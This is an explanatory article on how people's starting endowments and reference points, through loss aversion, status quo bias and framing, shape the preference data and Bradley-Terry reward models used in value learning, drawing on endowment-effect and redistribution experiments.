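# How starting endowments and reference points shape preference data used for value learning

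## What are preference data, starting endowments and reference points?

Value learning is the practice of using human choices, ratings or behaviour to infer what an AI system should aim for. Developers use it when they cannot write the aim as a rule. For example, a program cannot check a reply to someone who has just lost a job as it would check a sum, so developers ask people to judge such replies and train the system on the recorded answers. These answers are called preference data, and most are judgements about which of two options is better.

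Those judgements depend partly on people's circumstances when they make them. A person's starting endowment is what they already have before being asked, such as an object, a service contract, an income or a place in a distribution. The reference point is the baseline against which they count an outcome as a gain or a loss, and it is often the status quo. Economists and psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly outside the context of AI. An AI system trained on people's answers may learn the effects of their endowments and reference points along with their preferences.

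It also matters what the answers are meant to be evidence of. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, the preferences that person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, and moral values. Preference data bear most directly on people's current preferences. Inferring interests or values from them requires a further argument, which Gabriel holds no amount of data can supply, because people's existing choices can be mistaken.

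### From comparisons to a score

The best-known way of training on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each option a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies that score highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers.

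A labeller typically sees a prompt with two replies and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. The winning reply need not be correct or even good, because the labeller has only judged it better than the other one. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models. Ordinary users add more when an app shows them two replies and asks which they like. AI judges now supply some too, but outsiders don't know how much. Because an AI judge owns nothing, starting position could affect its answers only through the human material it learned from or the wording of the question.

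To turn wins and losses into scores, most developers use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of option A. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose reply A has a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50 wins in 100, and a difference of 2 gives about 88. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

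Training runs this calculation backwards, estimating the score gap from the choices. If A won 73 of 100 comparisons, the gap that best fits the record is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.99. Nobody can solve for millions of texts one pair at a time, so a neural network computes each score from the prompt and the reply. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the penalty −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.31 when the network scores the chosen reply one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen reply one point below.

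Real labellers disagree with each other and with themselves, and the model allows for this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the labeller as an oracle that may be noisy or unreliable. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the usual account of the noise, in which each person has a hidden utility for each reply, a random disturbance shifts it at the moment of choice, and the person picks the reply with the higher shifted utility. If the disturbance follows a Gumbel distribution, this produces the σ formula. The same paper gives every labeller a separate utility function, but the standard procedure it describes averages win rates across labellers and fits a single r to the average.

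That last step assumes that the function r needs only a prompt and a reply as inputs, not who is answering or what that person has. Much of the later argument depends on this assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of "annotator effects" among the model's assumptions, along with transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), and adds that real data often violate them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) formally assumes that one reward function accounts for every comparison, and counts labellers with differing preferences as a violation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats labellers as random draws from a population whose overall choice probabilities the reward model tries to match. Under any of these descriptions, the model handles a lasting disagreement between a landlord and a tenant over a rent rule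 the same way it handles a tired labeller's mistake.

### One outcome, several reference points

The idea that r leaves out is central to prospect theory, the account of choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people normally think of small outcomes as gains, losses or neutral outcomes, such as things staying as they are, rather than in terms of total wealth.

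Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, turned this into a formula. Let x be the change from the reference point. Its subjective value is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

They estimated the constants from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure sums on a computer. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, so each further dollar matters a little less than the one before. The median λ, which measures loss aversion (the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size), was 2.25. The students' answers to a simpler set of questions in the same study also showed loss aversion. They typically wanted a chance of winning $202 before they would accept a coin toss that might lose them $100.

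A scheme that pays everyone $300 a month would be a gain of $100 for someone who currently receives $200 and a loss of $100 for someone who currently receives $400. The gain is worth 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and the loss is worth about −129.5, even though both people would end up with $300.

Self-interest alone would put these two people on opposite sides, but loss aversion makes the objection more than twice as strong as the support. Loss aversion can also change an answer by itself, when nobody is richer than anybody else. For example, two flats might have the same rent, with one roomier and the other nearer to work. Assume each advantage is worth the same as $100 on the scale above, though applying the money figures to space and travel time is only an illustration. Moving from the roomy flat to the near one then brings a gain of 57.5 and a loss of 129.5, for a total of −72.

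| Where the person lives now | Value of taking the roomy flat | Value of taking the near flat | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roomy flat | 0 | −72 | Roomy |
| The near flat | −72 | 0 | Near |
| Somewhere cramped and remote | 57.5 | 57.5 | No preference |

All three people have the same value function and compare the same two flats, but no single pair of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three answers. The newcomer's answer requires equal scores, while each resident's answer requires a different flat to score higher.

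*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, somewhat below 2.25, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. But Chapman, Snowberg, Wang and Camerer (2024) ran three surveys with real stakes on representative samples of Americans, totalling 3,000 people, and found that around half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that would lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students and other laboratory volunteers, had put the loss-averse share at 70 to 90 per cent. Loss aversion was also more common among people with high cognitive ability. The average is therefore solid for the kinds of people researchers have usually tested, but it may be a poor guide to any particular pool of labellers.

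Loss aversion does not apply to every exchange either. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, point out that a shopkeeper does not experience selling stock as a loss, and they expect the effect mainly in people who own things for use. Theorists still disagree about what sets the reference point. Some models base it on a person's expectations, while Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, derives it from the chooser's own maximization. The choice of theory affects which outcomes count as losses. If expectations set the reference point, the person with $200 who had expected $350 would see the $300 as a loss.

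### Four routes from position to answer

Loss aversion is one way a person's starting position can affect their answer. It contributes to the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more when they own it than when they do not. Researchers usually measure this effect as the gap between willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take to give something up, and willingness to pay (WTP), the most that person would pay to get it. Kahneman and colleagues also attribute status quo bias, a preference for the current option because it is current, to loss aversion. The distinguishing feature of loss aversion is that its effect persists even when everyone has the same options and the same means. In one experiment, students who owned a mug required more than twice as much money to give it up as other students required to choose cash over a mug, although both groups could leave with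 exactly the same things.

Self-interest differs in that it can shape preferences even when people don't weigh losses more heavily than gains. People who know their place in a distribution may favour rules because they can see that those rules would benefit them. A high earner, for example, may oppose a tax because it would cost them a lot. Describing the tax against another baseline would not change its cost, so it would not change a purely self-interested answer. Such an answer should change if people don't know their own positions, which is the idea behind the veil of ignorance, where people choose rules for a group without knowing which position in it they will occupy.

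A third influence on preference data is what people can afford and what they have learned to expect. Willingness to pay cannot exceed ability to pay, so someone with $50 to spare will not bid $100 for a medicine, however badly they need it. A learner that treats bids as strength of preference will underestimate the need. Expectations can also distort the data, even when no price is involved. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that a person who has had a life of misfortune may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone raised in comfort. Philosophers call wants that have shrunk or shifted in this way adaptive preferences. Unlike an income limit, adaptation changes the want itself, so even a careful and honest interview may not reveal it. Gabriel worries that an AI system acting on such preferences would be acting on data that reflect "entrenched discrimination".

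In the fourth route, whoever writes the question sets the reference point. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which people chose between a cheaper car insurance policy that limited the right to sue and a more expensive one that preserved it. When the cheaper policy was the default, 23 per cent paid extra for the full right. When the full right was the default, 53 per cent kept it. The two groups differed only in which option the form presented as already theirs. Loss aversion may well be the mechanism here too, with the default serving as the reference point, but that default came from the form rather than from anything in the respondents' lives.

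This last influence can also affect reward learning. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that the learned reward function improved when the question was reworded so that labellers judged behaviour by how much it changed the expected return. A rewording meant to make them judge by regret had no consistent benefit. Labellers also have defaults, such as a liking for concise replies or a familiar format. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), Bradley-Terry scores can reflect these defaults as if they were considered judgements.

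In real data, different explanations for a preference can be hard to separate. Kahneman and colleagues describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable supply and some with frequent outages. Most people in each group ranked their existing combination of service and price first, as loss aversion predicts. But the questionnaire also marked one combination as the status quo, which may have nudged people towards it. Income differed little between the groups, so ability to pay probably explains little of the result. Households with frequent outages may also have adapted, by learning to cope with them or even enjoy them, and Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

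### From answers to lock-in

These routes may carry the present distribution of resources into trained systems. The strong form of this concern is lock-in, where a system trained on present preferences or distributions preserves them long term. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives one reason to take lock-in seriously. It argues that Bradley-Terry reward learning can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule that merges many people's preferences into one ranking for all of them. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it also lacks "a theory of whose preferences count".

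A tilt in the answers can produce lock-in only if it is large on questions where resources are at stake, it survives the pooling of answers from many labellers with different starting points, and the finished system acts on the resulting scores in ways that affect who gets what. Much preference data would not meet the first condition. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely a matter of style, and one of his examples is a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a labeller's income has no obvious bearing. The concern is stronger where people ask a system about rents, taxes, wages or inheritance, and the labellers who judged its replies had rents, taxes and wages of their own.

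## How much does what people already have change what they say they want?

What people start with can bias a trained system only if it changes their answers substantially. The simplest way to measure that change is to assign starting positions at random. If an experimenter gives a coffee mug to every other person in a room, the two groups should have liked mugs equally beforehand, so any difference in how much they then say a mug is worth comes from owning one.

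### Mugs, pens and chocolate

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested this with 44 students in a law and economics class at Cornell University. The students first traded tokens. Each student's form stated how much cash the experimenters would pay that student for a token, from $0.25 to $8.75. Half the students had a token they could sell, and the other half could buy one. Students had no reason to grow attached to the tokens, so this stage tested whether they understood the rules. They did, making 12, 11 and 10 trades in three rounds, when economic theory predicted 11 in each.

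The experimenters then gave 22 of the students mugs that sold for $6 in the campus bookstore, and ran four more rounds under the same rules. A random draw decided which round would count. Because the mugs were handed out by chance, about half of them should have been sold to people who liked them better, which again meant 11 trades. The students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades in the four rounds. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the median buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75. Pens with a visible price tag of $3.98 traded slightly more often, at four or five trades a round.

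Owners might have been haggling, asking for more than they would accept. To rule this out, the experimenters told another 59 students that a random draw would set the price, so their answers could not influence it. The median owner still asked $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

Owners were also richer than buyers by the value of a mug. Comparing owners with choosers, who started without a mug and picked between a mug and cash at each price, removes that difference. Kahneman and colleagues made this comparison at two Canadian universities, and at the second they left the price tags on the mugs.

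| Median value of a mug | Owners | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Fraser University, 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| University of British Columbia, 117 students | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Owners valued the mug 2.3 times as highly as choosers did in the first experiment and twice as highly in the second. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from owners' reluctance to sell and that buyers part with their cash fairly easily. The first experiment supports this better than the second, where buyers valued the mug at little more than half of what choosers did.

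They also report no sign that the gap shrank with practice. That is fair for the Cornell students, but the results are less clear for 74 students at Simon Fraser, where the ratio of median selling price to median buying price fell from 3.8 to 1.8 over five rounds of mug trading. Practice may weaken the effect without removing it, since these students still made only 8 of about 18 predicted trades in the last round.

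Offering to swap one object for another tests the effect of ownership without involving money. Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, gave one class of students a mug, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered to swap the mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. A second class started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third class started with nothing and chose between the two.

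| What the students started with | Number of students | Ended with the mug | Ended with the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Nothing | 55 | 56% | 44% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |

This is a very large effect for a few minutes of ownership. Someone who saw only the first class would conclude that students much prefer mugs, and someone who saw only the second would conclude the opposite. In another test, Knetsch found that students who started with two small chocolate bars valued them at about $1.83 each on average, compared with $0.90 for students who started with two dollars.

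Owning a thing may make people more reluctant to give it up without making them like it more. The 1991 review by Kahneman and colleagues describes an experiment in which half of a class of 63 received pens. When the experimenters later offered everyone a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56 per cent of the pen owners chose the pen, against 24 per cent of the others. Yet when the students had ranked six possible gifts by attractiveness, the owners had not ranked pens any higher than the others had.

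A labeller who compares two chatbot replies owns neither of them, so the mug result gives little reason to expect a large distortion in that kind of preference data. Asking people whether they would give up a tenancy right in return for lower rent is much closer to Knetsch's swap. Physical possession may matter as well. In informal pilot tests, Kahneman and colleagues found weaker effects when people had only a chance of receiving an object, or a right to receive it later.

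### A current option that exists only on paper

Most survey questions don't give people anything, but they can still describe one option as what people already have. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser tested the effect of this description in 1988. One of their questions asked people to imagine inheriting money and choose between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some people read that they had inherited cash, while others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four investments and that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. Across their questions, an option became significantly more popular when the text presented it as the status quo, and its advantage grew with the number of alternatives. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that incumbency alone would lead an office holder to beat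 an equally liked challenger by 59 per cent to 41.

The original samples were rather small for the effects they were meant to detect. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 311 and then 316 American participants recruited online. They found the bias in three of the four. It was strongest in a question about how a highway safety commission should split its budget between safer cars and safer roads. The odds of choosing a given split were at least 2.5 times as high when the question described that split as the current one as when it described another split that way. A 2.5-fold increase in odds would raise an option's share from 25 per cent to about 45 per cent.

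None of the participants owned the commission's budget or would have lost a job if the money had been reallocated. The existing division still attracted support, which suggests that a status quo can influence people who have no personal stake in it. People also sometimes protect what belongs to others.

The fourth question, about the colour of a new car, gave little or no support for the bias. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because the buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the colour and knows exactly what will arrive. In the question about college jobs, however, a person who imagines leaving a job may also imagine moving house, having to find new friends and disliking the new colleagues. Some of what looks like attachment to the status quo could therefore be a sensible guess about drawbacks that the question didn't mention.

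People still show status quo bias when the stakes are real. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou, 2020) found a strong bias in a laboratory experiment with money lotteries, in which each participant made a single choice. Making the risky lottery the default shifted part of the group from avoiding risk to seeking it.

Car insurance provides a test outside the laboratory. Pennsylvania made the full right to sue the default, while New Jersey made people pay extra for it. According to Xiao and colleagues, a 1993 study of actual drivers found that 75 per cent of Pennsylvanians kept the full right and only 20 per cent of New Jersey drivers bought it. That 55-point gap is wider than the 30-point gap in the earlier questionnaire about the same two schemes. However, the comparison between drivers is less controlled, since those in the two states differ in other ways and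 some probably never read the form.

A reference point can change people's choices even when both options are new. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people imagined leaving a training job and choosing between job A, with limited contact with others and a 20-minute commute, and job D, with moderately sociable work and a 60-minute commute. When the old job had been isolated but only 10 minutes away, 70 per cent chose A, compared with 33 per cent when it had been very sociable but 80 minutes away. Although nobody could keep the old job, people still judged losses against it, so leaving the status quo out of a survey's answer options is not enough to remove its influence.

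### Households and their power cuts

Studies using mugs and imaginary inheritances are easy to control but provide little evidence about positions people have lived in for years. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied one such position, the reliability of a household's electricity. This is the Californian survey mentioned earlier, which covered roughly 1,500 customers with reliable or unreliable supply. According to Kaj Sotala's *What cost for irrationality*, which relies on a book by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, households with poor service had 15 outages a year lasting four hours on average, while those with good service had three lasting two hours. The first group was therefore without power for about 60 hours a year and the second for about six.

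Each household ranked six combinations of reliability and price, including the one it already had. The households knew that their answers would help determine company policy. The 1991 review gives their first choices.

| Household's current service | Ranked its own package first | Ranked the other group's reliability first | Price change attached to switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60.2% | 5.7% | 30% lower |
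| Frequent outages | 58.3% | 5.8% | 30% higher |

The remaining third or so of each group spread their first choices over the other four packages.

If the two groups paid similar rates, which the review does not state, both faced much the same choice between about 54 more hours of power a year and saving about 30 per cent of the current bill. Whichever group it was in, a household should have wanted the reliable service if it thought the extra hours were worth the money, and the cheaper service if it didn't. But what people wanted depended heavily on what they already had, and a reward model with one score for each package would have to fit both groups' answers with the same scores.

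This is the closest evidence so far to the questions about rent or taxes that raise the concern about lock-in, because it deals with a service that people depend on and receive unequally. It is weaker evidence about cause than the mug experiments because no one assigned the outages at random, and households may have adapted to them. Households that hoped for fewer outages at no extra charge also had a tactical reason not to tell the company they would pay 30 per cent more.

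People may also prefer what they have because they know more about it. One reader of Sotala's post argued that a household has years of evidence that its own deal is tolerable, but only the company's word about the alternative. Both groups could then be right to keep their current deals, given what each had learned. Another reader replied that the packages were precise and differed in only a few easily understood ways, so hidden drawbacks were unlikely. This reply seems stronger for households asked to accept more outages than for those asked to pay for fewer, since a customer with 15 outages a year has some reason to doubt a promise of three.

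The pattern seen in California also appears among Israeli households. In *Response bias in a conjoint analysis of power outages*, Beenstock, Goldin and Haitovsky separately estimated people's resistance to any change and their tendency to demand more money for worse service than they would pay for better service. Both effects were pronounced and varied with the respondent's characteristics, so subtracting the same average correction from everyone's answers would overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

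### How wide is the gap for other goods?

For mugs, willingness to accept is roughly twice willingness to pay. The ratio can be much higher for things people do not usually buy and sell. Knetsch cites a survey in which hunters would pay an average of $247 to prevent the loss of a duck habitat but would want $1,044 to accept the loss. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* covers a wide range of goods and reports that willingness to accept is usually substantially larger than willingness to pay.

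Wang, Yan and Li (2025) found a more moderate gap in health care. Their review, *A systematic review of the willingness-to-accept and willingness-to-pay disparities*, covered 28 articles containing 35 studies or subgroups. The median ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay was 1.61. Willingness to accept was higher in 29 cases and lower in six, and the ratios ranged from 0.14 to 29.19.

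The median varied with the type of good. It was 3.55 where the health outcome was uncertain and 1.53 for informal care, such as looking after a relative. It was 1.3 in studies of patients and 3.55 in studies of the public, although the two groups often valued different things. These are mostly answers to hypothetical questions. Income can also widen the gap, because it limits only what people can pay.

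The highest ratio (29.19) and the two lowest (0.14 and 0.16) get more attention than they deserve, because all three rest on low response rates. They come from Nigerian studies of services to prevent mothers passing HIV to their children. In the study with the highest ratio, only 4.8 per cent of 104 people, about five, answered the question about compensation, while 97.1 per cent said what they would pay.

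Among the 14 studies that gave response rates for both questions, Wang and colleagues found significantly fewer answers to the compensation question in six and significantly more in two. The 1991 review by Kahneman and colleagues notes that in environmental surveys, half or more of the respondents have often refused to name a price for a loss or have demanded an infinite one. An analyst who drops these people excludes some of those most attached to what they have, so the remaining answers understate the gap. The same could happen in a preference dataset if labellers can skip a comparison they find offensive.

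### Why do owners ask for more?

The usual explanation is loss aversion. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, set out the standard model. Let G be what a good is worth to someone in money, and let λ measure loss aversion as before. If each dollar matters equally, then

WTA = λG and WTP = G/λ.

An owner counts giving up the good as a loss and so multiplies its value by λ. A buyer counts the money spent as a loss and so offers less. If G is $3 and λ is 2, the owner asks $6 and the buyer offers $1.50, a ratio of λ², or four. The first row of the mug table fits a modified version in which giving up the mug counts as a loss but spending cash does not. Choosers put G at $3.12, buyers offer nearly that much, and owners ask $7.12, which implies a λ of about 2.3.

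A good fit does not show that an explanation is correct, because other explanations can account for the same prices. *Experimenting with the Coase theorem* finds four explanations for the mug-market results. The Coase theorem holds that, if bargaining costs nothing, goods end up with the same people regardless of who owned them first. Only the explanation that Kahneman and colleagues favour conflicts with the theorem.

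One rival explanation is that people misunderstand the task. Someone used to markets may ask high and offer low out of habit, even when the rules make it best to state their true value. The token rounds count against this, since the same students traded tokens almost exactly as theory predicted. But each token's value was printed on the form, so students who could price tokens may still have been unsure how to price a mug. In a 2005 experiment, the economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained participants in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their decisions anonymous. They found no significant gap for mugs. But Dietmar Fehr, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler repeated the procedure in 2015 and did find a gap, in a paper subtitled *A Failed Replication of Plott and Zeiler*.

 

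*Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005) also disputes the usual reading of Knetsch's swaps. His procedure leaves room for doubt, because students who wanted to trade had to hold up a coloured sheet in front of the class, and a shy student might have kept the mug to avoid this. Others might have taken the experimenter's gift as a hint that it was the better object. Both explanations fit Knetsch's test with money less well, since students wrote down their terms. He also stopped the session for any group in which more than a quarter of the students failed a practice question, so most of those who continued understood how to answer.

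Another possible explanation is that owners set their prices by what they believe the market price to be. An owner who thinks a mug sells for $6 may refuse $4 because it looks like a bad deal, even if the mug is worth only $3 to that owner. In *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market* (2021), Achtypi and colleagues asked people what they thought the market prices were. The mug experiments fit this explanation, since owners' prices were close to the shop price, and choosers, who were not selling anything, had no bad sale to avoid. Knetsch's swaps are harder to explain this way. The chocolate cost about $6 in local shops and the mug $4.95, so students given the mug should have swapped it if they cared about getting a good deal, but 89 per cent kept it.

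Chapman and colleagues tested the loss-aversion account more directly. If it is right, people who are most averse to losses in gambles should also show the widest gap between selling and buying prices. They ran four surveys with real payments on representative samples totaling 4,000 American adults. Each participant both bought and sold two lottery tickets, and the surveys included three measures of loss aversion. Lottery tickets suited the test because the price gap and loss aversion were then both measured in money. With mugs, finding no relationship could just mean that people feel differently about losing mugs and losing cash.

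The gap appeared in every sample, but Chapman and colleagues found little evidence that it was related to loss aversion, even when they corrected for measurement error or looked only at people who took longer to answer. A person's selling price also barely predicted their buying price. Loss-tolerant people, whose λ is below 1, are another problem for the standard model. It predicts that they will pay more for a ticket than they would accept for it, so if around half of Americans are loss tolerant, such reversals should be very common.

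Other studies have found mixed results. An earlier one with highly selected students found the positive relationship that the model predicts, and Chapman and colleagues partly reproduced it in two student samples. They also saw noisy signs of it among participants who scored in the top 5 to 10 per cent on a measure of intelligence. A German study that used a physical object and no students also found the relationship, but a later one with a representative German sample did not. Loss aversion may well explain much of the behaviour seen in university classrooms but less of it elsewhere, which would make classroom results a weaker basis for correcting answers from a general pool of labellers.

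Caution is another explanation that fits the American data. A cautious person who thinks a lottery ticket is worth somewhere between $3 and $6 to them will not sell it for less than $6 or pay more than $3 for it. Uncertainty about the ticket's value can therefore produce the gap even in someone who has no special dislike of losses. Caution could also explain the wider gaps for uncertain health outcomes, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

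### Which correction fits which cause?

The remedy depends on the explanation. If people have misread the task, a developer can give them clearer instructions and practice, and their later answers are better evidence of what they wanted all along. If they are guessing at a market price, it should help to tell them the price or ask only how much they would use the thing. If they are being cautious, they need information, perhaps a trial of the unfamiliar option, and a way for their uncertainty to be recorded.

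An owner who understands the procedure, knows the price and has tried the alternative may still have a real dislike of loss. Adjusting that owner's answer towards a chooser's would replace the owner's view with the view of someone in a different position, rather than correct a misunderstanding of the question.

The household with 15 outages a year could belong in any of these groups, and its recorded first choice would be the same in each case. Clearer wording might change its choice if it misread the packages, as might a guarantee if it doubted that the company would deliver. It may also have understood the offer and minded a higher bill more than the outages.

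## Do judgements of fair shares depend on the starting distribution and how it is described?

Experiments on redistribution suggest that developers can't fully avoid the influence of starting positions by asking only people with no stake in the outcome. Someone dividing money between two strangers has nothing to gain or lose, unlike a household that ranks electricity packages with its own bills and power cuts in mind. But people with no stake still take account of what others had to begin with, and they may also respond to whether one group is described as having more or the other as having less.

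### Twenty dollars and two strangers

Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022), in *Reference points and redistributive preferences*, asked Americans how two strangers should share $20. A coin flip had given $5 to person A and $15 to person B, and the chooser could move any whole number of dollars between them. Moving $5 from B to A would leave both with $10. Choosers received the same small fee whatever they did. Two common reasons for accepting inequality did not apply, because neither stranger had earned the money and a transfer would not make anyone work less.

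The experiment varied whether the strangers, A and B, knew their starting amounts. In the control version, they would learn only their final amounts. In the treatment version, they already knew what they had started with, so B would find out that $15 had become, say, $10. A and B would not learn about each other or the chooser in either version, so the chooser had no reason to worry about what they would think.

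Control choosers moved $4.35 on average, or 87 per cent of the $5 needed for equality. Treatment choosers moved about $0.75 less. Most of the difference came from people who moved no money, who made up about 12 per cent of the control group and over 25 per cent of the treatment group. Hardly anyone in either group chose an amount between $0 and $5.

Tversky and Kahneman's value formula, with their median estimates, helps explain this all-or-nothing pattern. If B knows about the $15, taking $5 away is a loss worth about −9.3, while giving $5 to A is a gain worth about 4.1. The loss outweighs the gain for a transfer of any size, so a chooser who added the two values would move nothing. If neither stranger knows, each counts the whole payment as a gain from zero. Two payments of $10 are then worth about 15.2 in total, slightly more than the 15.0 or so for payments of $5 and $15, so equality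 is slightly better. Moving $2 in the treatment version would be a poor compromise, because it would disappoint B and still leave the two unequal. Nearly three-quarters of the treatment group moved money anyway, so most of them evidently cared more about equality than about B's disappointment.

The full sample contained 2,352 people in ten sessions. Nine sessions used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2014, and the tenth used a nationally representative panel in 2019. The effect was not significant at the 5 per cent level in four sessions, and in two of those, including the representative panel, it was not significant at the 10 per cent level either. Chance would produce about that many non-significant results with only 187 to 308 new participants in each session. When Charité and colleagues simulated ten sessions with the same true effect in each, an average of 3.5 missed the 5 per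 cent level and 2.5 missed the 10 per cent level.

Each participant also answered the other version of the question immediately afterwards. Comparing each person's two answers gave a similar difference of $0.66, which was significant at the 10 per cent level or better in all ten sessions. Most of the transfers were hypothetical, but the effect remained significant in a session where choosers knew that each decision had a one-in-ten chance of being carried out with real people.

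### Why would the strangers' knowledge matter?

Choosers might have thought that the coin flip gave B a right to the $15, or preferred to leave things as they were. Either attitude should have made them redistribute less in both versions, since the starting amounts were the same and the on-screen slider began at $5 and $15 each time. Charité and colleagues reject simple forms of both explanations because the control group split the money almost equally. A looser idea of ownership is harder to rule out, namely that people may feel B has a stronger claim to money B knows about than to money B doesn't know about.

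Telling someone that they have $15 could also sound like a promise. To test this, Charité and colleagues ran a session in which the strangers had also heard that their amounts might go up or down. The effect was somewhat smaller but still significant at the 10 per cent level (p = 0.096). They take this as evidence that broken promises are not the main cause, but it is rather weak evidence, because a session of about 200 people is too small to show whether the warning removed half of the effect or none of it. Charité and colleagues can more confidently dismiss the idea that choosers were protecting B's spending plans, since B had not yet received any money.

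Disappointment therefore remains the best explanation, though few choosers mentioned it. At the end, participants described whether and how the strangers' knowledge had changed their thinking. Among those who had answered the two versions differently, the most common reply was that it had made no difference. A few wrote about disappointing someone or about a person losing money. A developer who asked labellers to explain their ratings could easily miss this kind of influence.

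Labellers who don't show this effect would not be easy to find, since it did not differ detectably by sex, race, age, income, education or party. An earlier version of the paper, *Reference Points and Redistributive Preferences* (Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko, 2015), reported that the effect came from people who were themselves risk-seeking over losses, and suggested that they were projecting their own loss aversion onto the strangers. The 2022 version reports no stronger effect among more loss-averse people, and its different measures of loss aversion hardly agreed with each other.

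Charité and colleagues compared the size of the reference-point effect with the effect of merit. In another session, some choosers read that performance on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, had determined who started with $5 and who with $15. Others read that a coin flip had decided it. The strangers did not know their starting amounts in either case. Choosers who read about the test moved $1.81 less than those who read about the coin flip. Charité and colleagues calculate that the reference-point effect is 42 per cent as large as this merit effect, but only 206 people took part in the merit comparison, so the true figure could be nearer a third or two-thirds. Merit also led more people to make partial transfers. This fits the disappointment explanation, because a stranger who never knew about the $15 could not be disappointed by receiving $12.

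An experiment published in 2020 by the economists Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden found no comparable effect in the United States and only a small, apparently insignificant one in Norway. Charité and colleagues argue that the recipients in that experiment had weaker reference points. After two recipients had done a task, a lottery gave one of them $6 and the other nothing. Both knew that a third person could change this, and the money arrived days later, so the winner had little reason to count on the $6. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. It also leaves unclear how strong taxpayers' reference points are, since they usually know that rates can change and that other people have less, but have often lived on their incomes for years.

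Charité and colleagues came closer to that setting by asking about income tax. Participants read about a sales manager whose salary doubled to $250,000 when a larger company took over his firm, either this year or five years ago, and then chose his tax rate. They chose an average of about 29 per cent for the recent raise. Across this question and a similar one about a lottery winner, the average rate was 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower when the money had started five years earlier. For comparison, supporters of Mitt Romney in the 2012 election chose rates about three points below those of Barack Obama's supporters. For the lottery winner alone, the effect of timing was smaller and not statistically significant.

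Spending longer at the higher salary may well strengthen the manager's reference point, but it could also affect participants' judgements in other ways. They could have given him credit for five years' work at the larger company, or assumed that he had bought a house and put his children in private school. Or they could have thought him better able to pay a high tax, since five years on $250,000 should leave him with more savings. Charité and colleagues therefore call the result only suggestive.

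### When existing pay gaps seem fair

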